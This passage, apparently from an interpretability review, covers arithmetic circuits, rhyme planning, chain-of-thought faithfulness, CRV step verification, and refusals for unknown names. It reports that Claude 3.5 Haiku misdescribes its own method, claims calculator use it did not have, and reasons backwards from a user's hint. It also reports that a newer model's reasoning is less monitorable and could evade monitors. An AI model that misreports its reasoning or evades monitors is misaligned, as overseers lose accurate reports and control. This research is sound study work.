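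Neurons and transcoder features may look alike here because they are sometimes nearly the same thing. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features that read and write along almost the same directions as a single neuron. These features were a minority of the dictionary but typically made up more than half of all feature activity in late layers. In their case studies, behaviour that earlier work had explained with only neurons or only transcoders appeared in both. They did not study Haiku's CLT, so it remains unknown how many of its addition features are nearly equivalent to single neurons.

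### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, belong to the first camp. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same models as Nikankin and colleagues, but began with how the models represent numbers. They found that a model's vector for a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

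The first quantity grows linearly with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives the number a position on a circle, and that position repeats every T steps, so the circle for T = 10 represents the last digit. Combining the linear quantity with a circle produces a helix.

On such circles, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle for T = 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle for T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

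To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with a different first number and replaced its vector for that number with the helix's approximation of the vector for the original number. The logit of the original answer rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They also fitted waves with these four periods to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons. Using the fitted values gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real ones. But they could not find out how the MLPs turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other models. They accept that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses.

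The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a wave with a threshold can look exactly like a rule. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum. The input is 1 when the sum ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron fires only when the sum ends in 5, and its operand plot consists of evenly spaced diagonals. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of their important features have operand plots like those of the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves. In these terms, the last-digit path has the same function as the circle for T = 10, and the size paths have the same function as the longest circle and the line.

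Waves with these periods do not describe some of Haiku's important features, which respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95. Nikankin and colleagues similarly objected that earlier work on waves gave only a partial picture. However, Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT may not divide the calculation in the simplest way, and that some less important features may be by-products of a periodic representation.

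More recent work on Llama 3.1 8B brings the two accounts closer together. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in a single layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer, that help to add two numbers. The neurons fall into separate groups, and each group computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. As in the heuristic account, a few individual neurons do the computation, but their outputs match the waves in the other account.

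The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. At least in this model, this reuse favours a general procedure over a loose collection of rules memorised for particular problems, though it doesn't rule out additional rules. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the waves tenfold to change the answer by editing them alone, which they take as a sign that the waves may not fully control the later steps. Nobody has run the same tests on Haiku.

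### How Haiku describes its own method

Researchers at Anthropic also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in a conversation and then asked how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But when the researchers traced the answer "95" in this conversation, they found the same kinds of features as in the shorter prompt, including the lookup features and the separate estimate of size.

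Haiku's description is right that 6 and 9 are combined to give a last digit of 5, but the carrying it describes is unsupported. The absence of a carry feature in the graph is only weak evidence against carrying, because a graph leaves out some of what a model does. The interventions are more informative. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the sum of the ones, but when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed Haiku's last-digit path, the size path stayed mostly intact.

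According to the researchers, Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry the 1, and the model learned to produce similar ones. Training also gave it circuits that predict the right number, but nothing required its explanations to match those circuits. This example doesn't show whether the reasoning that models write before an answer is any more accurate.

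Other language models may carry when they do arithmetic. *Addition in Four Movements* cites studies that found attention heads for carrying in a 7-billion-parameter model, and separate stages for adding columns and passing on carries in other models. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained only on multiplication represents the carry explicitly. Its training examples had a space before each digit of the answer, and the model stored the carry for the next digit at the position of the space. According to the paper, large pretrained models differ because their training data never forced them to carry systematically.

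## Writing a rhyming couplet: choosing the last word first

On the Dallas and addition prompts, the model writes its answer immediately, but a rhyme comes at the end of a line, so the earlier words have to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

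A model could produce this line in two ways. It could improvise, writing "His hunger was like a starving" and only then picking a word that rhymes with "grab it". Or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" before it starts the line and then writing words that lead to it. Language models predict one token at a time, so improvisation is the natural guess. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find it, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the end of the line to promote "rabbit".

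### Candidate words at the line break

Tracing "rabbit" backwards showed that many of the important features were active much earlier, on the newline token between the two lines. Features on the word "it" at the end of the first line activate features for rhyming with sounds such as "it" and "eet". These activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline token. The candidate features then have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme, which promote the output. The full graph also contains features for parts of possible endings, such as the "ab" sound in "grab".

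Feature inspection alone would have found a "rabbit" feature active at a line break, even though the next word is "His". This finding would have several possible explanations. The carrot in the first line may activate the feature by association, and "had to grab it" may suggest a habit. The model might also represent possible rhymes at the line break and never use them. The feature's label cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the features for planned words seem to be ordinary word features. The feature for the planned word "green", which Lindsey and colleagues found in another poem, is active on that word in many contexts, including misspellings.

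The graph also shows the feature's inputs and outgoing edges. The inputs from the rhyming features suggest that the candidates are present at least partly because they rhyme, and the edges to "say rabbit" suggest that the model uses them.

### From "rabbit" back to "like"

An edge to the final word is compatible with a weak kind of planning, in which the model stores a rhyme at the line break but does not use it until the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a second graph, for the word "like". There, the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active just before phrases such as "like a". According to the graph, the planned ending helped select a word three places before it.

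To test this in Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break and let the model write the whole line again. It then tended to write lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". If the features had controlled only the last word, we would expect something like "His hunger was like a starving habit". Suppressing them also removed the comparison, which is good evidence that the planned word shapes the middle of the line.

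They also tested the intervention at one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features, adding the "green" feature, and measuring the probability of a different final word. Only the intervention at the line break had an effect.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the result held beyond one couplet by injecting "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Without injection, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines lead naturally to their endings, though neither rhymes with "light". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70 per cent may include near-synonyms.

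The success rate measures how often an injected word takes effect, not how often Haiku plans. Like the swap from Texas to California, the injections may overstate what the features normally contribute. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the CLT may lack features for the planned words, or Haiku may not have planned.

### What counts as planning

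Researchers use "planning" to mean several things, some of which require much less evidence than others. The weakest claim is that someone can predict a future word from the model's current activations. Hanna and Ameisen argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this is not enough to show planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its later outputs are easy to predict from its activations, but it needs no plan to produce them.

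One definition of planning has two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word at some point after the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. For example, when a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would meet the first condition. It would meet the second only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

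The carrot couplet meets both conditions, because the "rabbit" features affect the last word and "like". Other definitions require more. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, require a feature that promotes a future token. Suppressing the feature must remove the future token from the output, and must change the next token and at least one token between the next and future tokens. Haiku's switch from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit" fits this pattern, counting "like" as the next token. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call planning successful only if the intermediate words make the planned word more likely. "Like a starving" plausibly does this for "rabbit", but the experiments on Haiku did not measure it.

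Haiku chose an ending early and wrote towards it. In everyday use, planning means working out which steps will reach a goal, and in which order, and the evidence doesn't show that Haiku did this. Two candidate words were active at once, but nothing indicates that the model worked out a line for each and compared them, or that it would have abandoned "rabbit" if the line had gone badly.

### Couplets in smaller open models

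Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They used sparse autoencoders to search for planning but found no feature that met their definition of it. The features promoting "habit" mattered only at the final token. Some features behind that choice responded to sounds such as "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". This resembles the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected in Haiku.

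Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using attribution graphs built from per-layer transcoders. The larger models start the second line with little planning, and the circuit that produces the rhyme acts mostly near the end of that line. There, features that represent approaching the end of a line cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where other features represent the rhyming sound. Similar sound features then become active in the second line and promote a word that rhymes.

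One test for forward planning suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, while it rhymes correctly about 60 per cent of the time without any intervention. So the features at the end of the first line affect a word many tokens later.

To test for backward planning, they compared two versions of the second line, one written with the intervention and one without. They removed the last word of each and asked the model to finish both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written towards the new rhyme, the line written with the intervention should have been easier to complete with a word that fit that rhyme. The model did about equally well on both, so they found little sign of backward planning.

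A few of the larger models' graphs contained features for specific upcoming words, such as a "say night" feature that was active before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote whole phrases that led to the word, and larger models did so more often. This looks like planning over a short phrase, but it occurred in only a small minority of couplets and depended on the steering strength.

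Maar and colleagues, who did not use transcoders, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the model's internal vectors at the end of lines with each rhyme, then added the difference between the two averages at a single token while the model wrote the next line. In nearly all the models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. It also changed words earlier in the line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

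Maar and colleagues measured backward planning by taking second lines written by the model, deleting the first line and the last word, and having the model fill in the last word again. Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match, so only the words of the second line can favour the original rhyme. In every model they tested, the original rhyme came back more often than expected by chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

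This test may detect effects that Hanna and Ameisen's test missed. Their steering pushed the model towards the new rhyme whichever line it was finishing, which could hide a small contribution from the line itself. But the test by Maar and colleagues may also count some improvisation as planning. If a model wrote without a target and ended the line as soon as a rhyming word fit, the words before that ending would favour the rhyme even though the model never planned it.

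### Storing a rhyme without using it

Steering on the last word of the first line has another weakness as evidence of a plan. It may change the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, much as if the user had written a different first line. The line break is a better place to look, because the model has processed the whole first line by then and the token itself has no sound. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

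In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what models represent at the line break with what they use. They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the rhyming word from the model's internal vector at one position. In the largest Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line.

They then ran each model on pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". During the first run, they replaced the vectors at one position with those from the second run and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the other first line. The table gives the results when they replaced the vectors at every layer.

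| Model | Replacing the last word | Replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on the line break. Probes also detected the rhyme there in Llama, but replacing the vectors changed almost nothing, so the model must have taken the rhyme from elsewhere, presumably from the last word. A "rabbit" feature at a line break could likewise have little effect on the rhyme. The percentages come from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but the gap between 67 and 2 per cent is far too large to be noise, and Maar and colleagues had singled out the same Gemma model with a different method.

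In that model, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. When they passed the other rhyme through these heads alone, the second line switched to that rhyme in 57 per cent of samples, compared with 63 per cent when they replaced the entire vector at the best single layer.

Anthropic has introduced a newer tool, natural language autoencoders, which convert a model's activations into readable text. For one couplet, the text indicates that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end with "rabbit". This is a richer form of feature inspection, but researchers still have to intervene to find out whether the model uses the information described in the text or only stores it.

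### An attempted replication of the position test

The claim that interventions work only at the line break has been the hardest to reproduce. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported a replication in small Gemma and Llama models. Suppressing one group of rhyme features and injecting another had a large effect at a single position, as in Haiku. But in a revised version, he pointed out that this position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, where an effect would be expected even if the model were improvising.

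His follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), covers six open CLTs and four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Random features also tended to have their largest effect at the last token, though the effect was far smaller. An effect at a single position is therefore evidence of planning only if that position comes well before the word it changes, as it does in Haiku.

Jacopin also injected rhyme words at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word became the first word of the line 703 times and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. The intervention strongly affected the next token but not the line's ending.

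Jacopin had chosen features by the words they directly promote, so he may have found features for saying a word immediately and missed those for planning it. Lindsey and colleagues had found theirs by tracing a graph back from the rhyme. To avoid the problem of choosing features, Jacopin ran a further test without transcoders. He replaced the entire internal vector at the line break with one from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Small models therefore do not seem to keep a usable rhyme at the line break, but this is weak evidence about Haiku, which is probably much larger.

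### Shorter plans in sentences and code

How a model plans a couplet depends only partly on its size. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters uses the line break, but Llama 3 with 70 billion does not. Planning also depends on the task, since models that barely plan a couplet can plan over shorter distances.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". Larger models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

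In its graph, features for accountants are active before the article and promote features for saying "an". When the researchers set features like these to zero, the correct "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in cases a model had got wrong, "an" became more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

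Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features simply promote the token "an" directly, which would hardly be planning. They repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through other features, as the graph indicates. The edges from "accountant" to those features play the same role as the edges from "rabbit" to the comparison features in Haiku, but here the plan covers only one word.

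The same model can plan on one task and improvise on a similar one. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model solved correctly. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave neither label to the other 36. The model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It often planned too, but towards a wrong token, so instruction tuning seems to improve plans the model could already make.

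In one problem, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. It first wrote "digits" and then called a function to sort them. A feature promoting "sort" was active just before the model wrote "digits", and suppressing that feature made the model begin a different program, which failed. This is convincing evidence that the model planned a few tokens ahead.

Another case suggests that the definition is too permissive. The program computes a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, with a formula that contains a 2. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for this 2 to a feature in the model's first layer, on the word "find" near the start of the instructions. At that point, the model had apparently not yet read which kind of number to compute. A feature there cannot represent a plan for this formula, even if suppressing it changes the program. An attribution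 graph could help rule out such cases by showing whether the feature received input from the part of the prompt that makes the 2 necessary.

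## Written reasoning compared with internal computation

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this chain of thought without special tools. Researchers call it faithful when it describes how the model reached its answer, and if it were always faithful, there would be much less need for graphs. Haiku's claim that it had carried a 1 was unfaithful, but Haiku wrote it after the answer, so it could not have affected the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, because the model predicts each new token from all the text so far, including what it has written itself.

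*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects cases in which the written steps cannot be the whole explanation. In some, a step contains an error but the final answer is right, so the model must have corrected the error in a computation it did not write down. In others, a subtle bias in the prompt lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent, with no sign of the bias in the written reasoning. These cases show that the written reasoning is incomplete, but they do not show what else the model computed.

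### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare Haiku's written reasoning with its internal computation in three answers to arithmetic problems. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. According to the graph, it reached its answer by computing the square root of 64, which matches the step it wrote.

The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot calculate directly. In one, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, so Haiku seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that the model made up an answer without regard for the truth.

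The claim about the calculator is false regardless of what the graph contains. But as with carrying in addition, the absence of a calculation from the graph is only weak evidence that Haiku did none. The guess may also have been informed, because cosines of random angles cluster near 1 and −1. About 29 per cent are above 0.9 or below −0.9, and only 6 per cent are between −0.1 and 0.1.

In the remaining problem, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4. In the graph, features for the user's 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 together activate features labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promote the digit 8. Haiku had worked backwards from the suggested answer, which Lindsey and colleagues call motivated reasoning.

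Checking the number might not have exposed this. If the angle is in radians, its cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so someone with a calculator might have accepted the step and attributed the small difference in the final answer to rounding.

Feature inspection would have given mixed evidence. Features for 4 and 5 would probably be active whether or not Haiku used these numbers, because both digits are in the text. The "4 / 5 → 0.8" features are more suspicious, since nothing in the problem calls for a division. But labelling them correctly requires recognising both input numbers, which researchers had failed to do when they mistook the 6 + 9 lookup feature for a feature about sums. The graph connects the user's 4 to the written 8 through the division.

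Lindsey and colleagues tested these connections by suppressing each group of features in the hinted problem. Suppressing any group weakened the groups that depended on it in the graph. Suppressing "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made answers beginning with 8 less likely, as expected for features that promote an 8. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and dividing by 5 also moved the answer away from 0.8. This is better evidence, because a real cosine calculation should not depend on those features.

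When the user's suggested answer changed, Haiku's reasoning in the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, Haiku always computed the root of 64 as 8 and ended with the correct answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself along the way. This experiment needs no access to the model's internals, and it gives strong evidence that the chain of thought depends on the hint only in the cosine problem. The graph mainly adds an explanation of how the hint affects the reasoning, which is through a division that Haiku never mentions.

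Other methods can detect the influence of a hint without a graph. *Thought Branches* (2025) has the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning many times from different points. This can show whether a hint changes the answer through one early sentence, one late sentence or a slight bias that builds up along the way. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looks for signs that the model would have answered differently without the hint. It checks the model's activations before the model has written anything and again after it has written its reasoning.

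Lindsey and colleagues call these prompts somewhat artificial and had a clear guess about what they would find, so the examples don't show that a graph would reveal unfaithful reasoning nobody suspected. The graph also doesn't explain why Haiku attended to the hint, because the method freezes attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended attribution graphs to explain these patterns.

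### Why one graph covers only one token

The graph of the hinted problem explains a single digit, the 8 in 0.8. A model runs once for each token it writes, and an attribution graph describes one of these runs. At one minute per graph, graphing a chain of thought with 1,000 tokens would take about 17 hours of computing. If a researcher then needed an hour to group the features in each graph by hand, the grouping would take about six months of full-time work.

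The graphs for different tokens also aren't connected automatically. Once the model has written a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next run, and a path traced backwards ends there. A graph for the final 4 in the hinted problem would probably lead back to the written 0.8 and the multiplication by 5, which is a correct calculation. The 0.8 would appear only as an input, like the words of the prompt, so someone who traced only the final answer could easily conclude that the reasoning was sound.

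Lindsey and colleagues had to trace several tokens to explain another of Haiku's responses. A user asked Haiku to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make what they spelled. Haiku wrote "BOMB", started to give instructions, and refused only at the start of its next sentence, with the word "However".

In the graph for "BOMB", separate paths supply the letters, and no feature combines them into the concept of a bomb. The graphs for the words "make a bomb" mostly show copying and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal. In the graph for "However", features for harmful requests receive input from features that are active on Haiku's own phrase "To make a bomb". So Haiku apparently detected the harmful request only after restating it. To reach this explanation, the researchers had to choose which words to trace and combine the resulting graphs.

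### Using graphs to find wrong steps

Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for signatures of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts and could be used in an automatic classifier. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built a similar classifier to find incorrect reasoning steps. They call the method circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV).

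They trained a transcoder with 131,072 features for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and built one graph per written step, at the step's last token. Nobody labels the features in these graphs. After pruning, software converts each graph into a list of statistics of three kinds:

- Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token and how evenly the model spreads its probability over other tokens.
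- Node statistics describe how active the features are, how much influence they have, which layers they are in and how much influence comes from error nodes.
- Topological statistics describe the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes are connected and how short the shortest path from the prompt to the output is.

A classifier made up of many small decision trees then learns to predict from these statistics whether the step is correct.

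The steps came from three tasks. Two used generated expressions with up to ten operators, one Boolean (combining "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not") and the other arithmetic. The third was GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. For the expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. For the word problems, they used the larger model's labels and checked some of them manually. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step in each chain, because a later step can be correct in itself but start from a wrong number.

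The table gives the percentage chance that each method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method using outputs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Best method using activations | 53.6 | 69.4 | 56.5 |
| CRV trained on the same task | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| CRV trained on Boolean only | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
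| CRV trained on arithmetic only | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| CRV trained on word problems only | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| CRV trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

When trained on the right task, CRV beat every method that used only the model's output probabilities or its activations. But only 1.2 per cent of the arithmetic steps were wrong, so even with its best score, CRV would raise many false alarms. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps, it would also have to flag 37 per cent of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. The best alternative would raise about 6,260.

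CRV transferred poorly between tasks. The classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than a simple measure of the model's outputs, although word problems also involve arithmetic. When trained on Boolean expressions, the classifier scored below chance on word problems. Training on all three tasks together fixed most of the transfer problem, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error. But it needs training examples of each kind, which makes it less useful for finding errors nobody has anticipated.

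It is also unclear how much the graphs' connections contributed. When Zhao and colleagues removed one kind of statistic at a time, the arithmetic score fell least without the topology statistics, from 92.5 to 90.9. It fell to 88.3 without the node statistics. Some node statistics, such as influence, depend on the edges, but others, such as activation strength, can be computed without a graph. None of the competing methods used transcoder activations alone. Part of CRV's advantage may therefore come from dividing the model into features rather than from tracing how they interact.

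Another difficulty is that a graph built at the end of the step "7 * 14 = 98" does not explain why the model wrote 98, because it traces what the model writes next. Zhao and colleagues also built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the new one. The scores fell to 86.0 on arithmetic and 68.7 on Boolean expressions but stayed the same on word problems.

So part of the signal is present before the error, and it may partly reflect how hard the problem is. On arithmetic, difficulty is not the whole explanation, because CRV kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues compared problems with the same number of operators. But they did not test graphs of the wrong number itself.

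### Correcting two wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to correct two arithmetic errors. In the first, the model had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)). It found that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero and let the model continue from just before the error, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

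The second expression was (−(5+(4*9))). The model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 to get −42. This time, Zhao and colleagues amplified a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 to get −41.

These corrections show that the features can affect the steps, but they are weak evidence that the graphs had found the cause of the errors. A multiplication feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, so suppressing it should make multiplication less likely even when multiplication is the correct step. The experiment doesn't explain why the feature was active too early. Zhao and colleagues present the corrections as a proof of concept and give no success rate over a larger set of errors.

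The CRV paper also says that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods and is not intended as a practical checker. The paper tests only one model and avoids newer reasoning models, whose longer chains of thought include searching and backtracking.

### Attempts to trace longer chains

One response to the one-token limit is to trace many tokens and merge the results. In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) start with a graph for the final answer and note which earlier tokens contributed to it. They then trace any of those tokens that the model wrote itself, and repeat until only tokens from the question remain. In the hinted cosine problem, this procedure could trace the final 4 back to the written 0.8, and the 0.8 back to the user's suggestion.

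The merged graph for a single chain shows that one token depended on another, but not how strongly. Its nodes represent tokens at particular layers rather than labelled features, so it would show the dependence on the user's 4 more readily than the division by 5. Dai and colleagues applied the method to models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each example took between half an hour and three hours on one H200 graphics processor.

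In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) trace only the most informative tokens. They object that CRV works only for short chains and that a correct step can still be unfaithful. The square root and cosine problems illustrate the second objection because 0.8 is a reasonable value in both.

Their method, CIE-Scorer, first discards the tokens in each sentence about which the model was most certain. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and calculates a necessity score:

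N = λ · D₁ + (1 − λ) · D₂

D₁ measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes, D₂ measures how much the model's later predictions change, and λ sets the balance between them. The method then combines this score with the model's uncertainty about the token and keeps the tokens that rank highest. It traces one graph per sentence, from the last selected token back to the other selected tokens. This requires much less tracing, but the model has to rewrite part of the sentence for every candidate token.

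A neural network compresses each sentence's graph into a vector. CIE-Scorer compares the sequence of these vectors with a second sequence that represents the written sentences, and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues report that it outperformed existing detectors on four datasets.

This result calls for caution because the vectors for the written sentences are averages of the model's own activations, so it compares two internal descriptions rather than the model with its text. The datasets' labels for unfaithful chains are also based on observable signs, which may miss unfaithful reasoning that looks convincing. A detector that agrees with these labels may therefore not have learned to recognise a case like the hinted cosine.

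*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how the written parts of a chain of thought depend on one another, without using attribution graphs. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the chain into units chosen by the user, leaves out one at a time, and measures how the probability of later units changes. Linear equations fitted to these changes give a score for each pair of units. In tests on four reasoning models, the scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of competing methods. However, a linear equation cannot fully represent the effect of two steps that matter only in combination. The method also describes dependence between pieces of text rather than the computation that connects them.

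### Monitoring the newest models

AI companies rely on written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, usually by having another model read it. Recent reports suggest this is becoming less dependable. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, a model the company began to release in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can tell what the model is doing.

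OpenAI says models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, and it reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. A model with this ability could leave out a step like the division by 5 even if a monitor was checking for it, but the ability isn't evidence that the model does this in ordinary use.

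Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before writing a token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning from its text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

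## Unknown names and multiple-choice questions: suppressed features and attention

An attribution graph contains only features that are active on its prompt, and it holds the attention patterns constant. These restrictions hid little of interest in the examples about state capitals and addition, but they hide most of the mechanism behind two other behaviours. A model's refusal to answer a question about someone it doesn't recognise depends on whether certain features stay off, and its choice of option in a multiple-choice question depends on where its attention heads attend. Researchers at Anthropic have extended the graphs to cover both.

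### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant. The name is invented, but the model continued with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable text prediction, since such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. Developers later train the model not to guess like this when it acts as an assistant. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

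In the graph for the first word of the apology, a path from features for sports to features for naming a sport competes with a path in which "can't answer" features promote the apology. In other text, the "can't answer" features are active where an assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information. Here, they receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, and from features for unfamiliar names. The unfamiliar-name features receive input from the name itself and from a general feature for first names. Both groups therefore seem to be on by default, and something has to switch them off before Haiku can answer.

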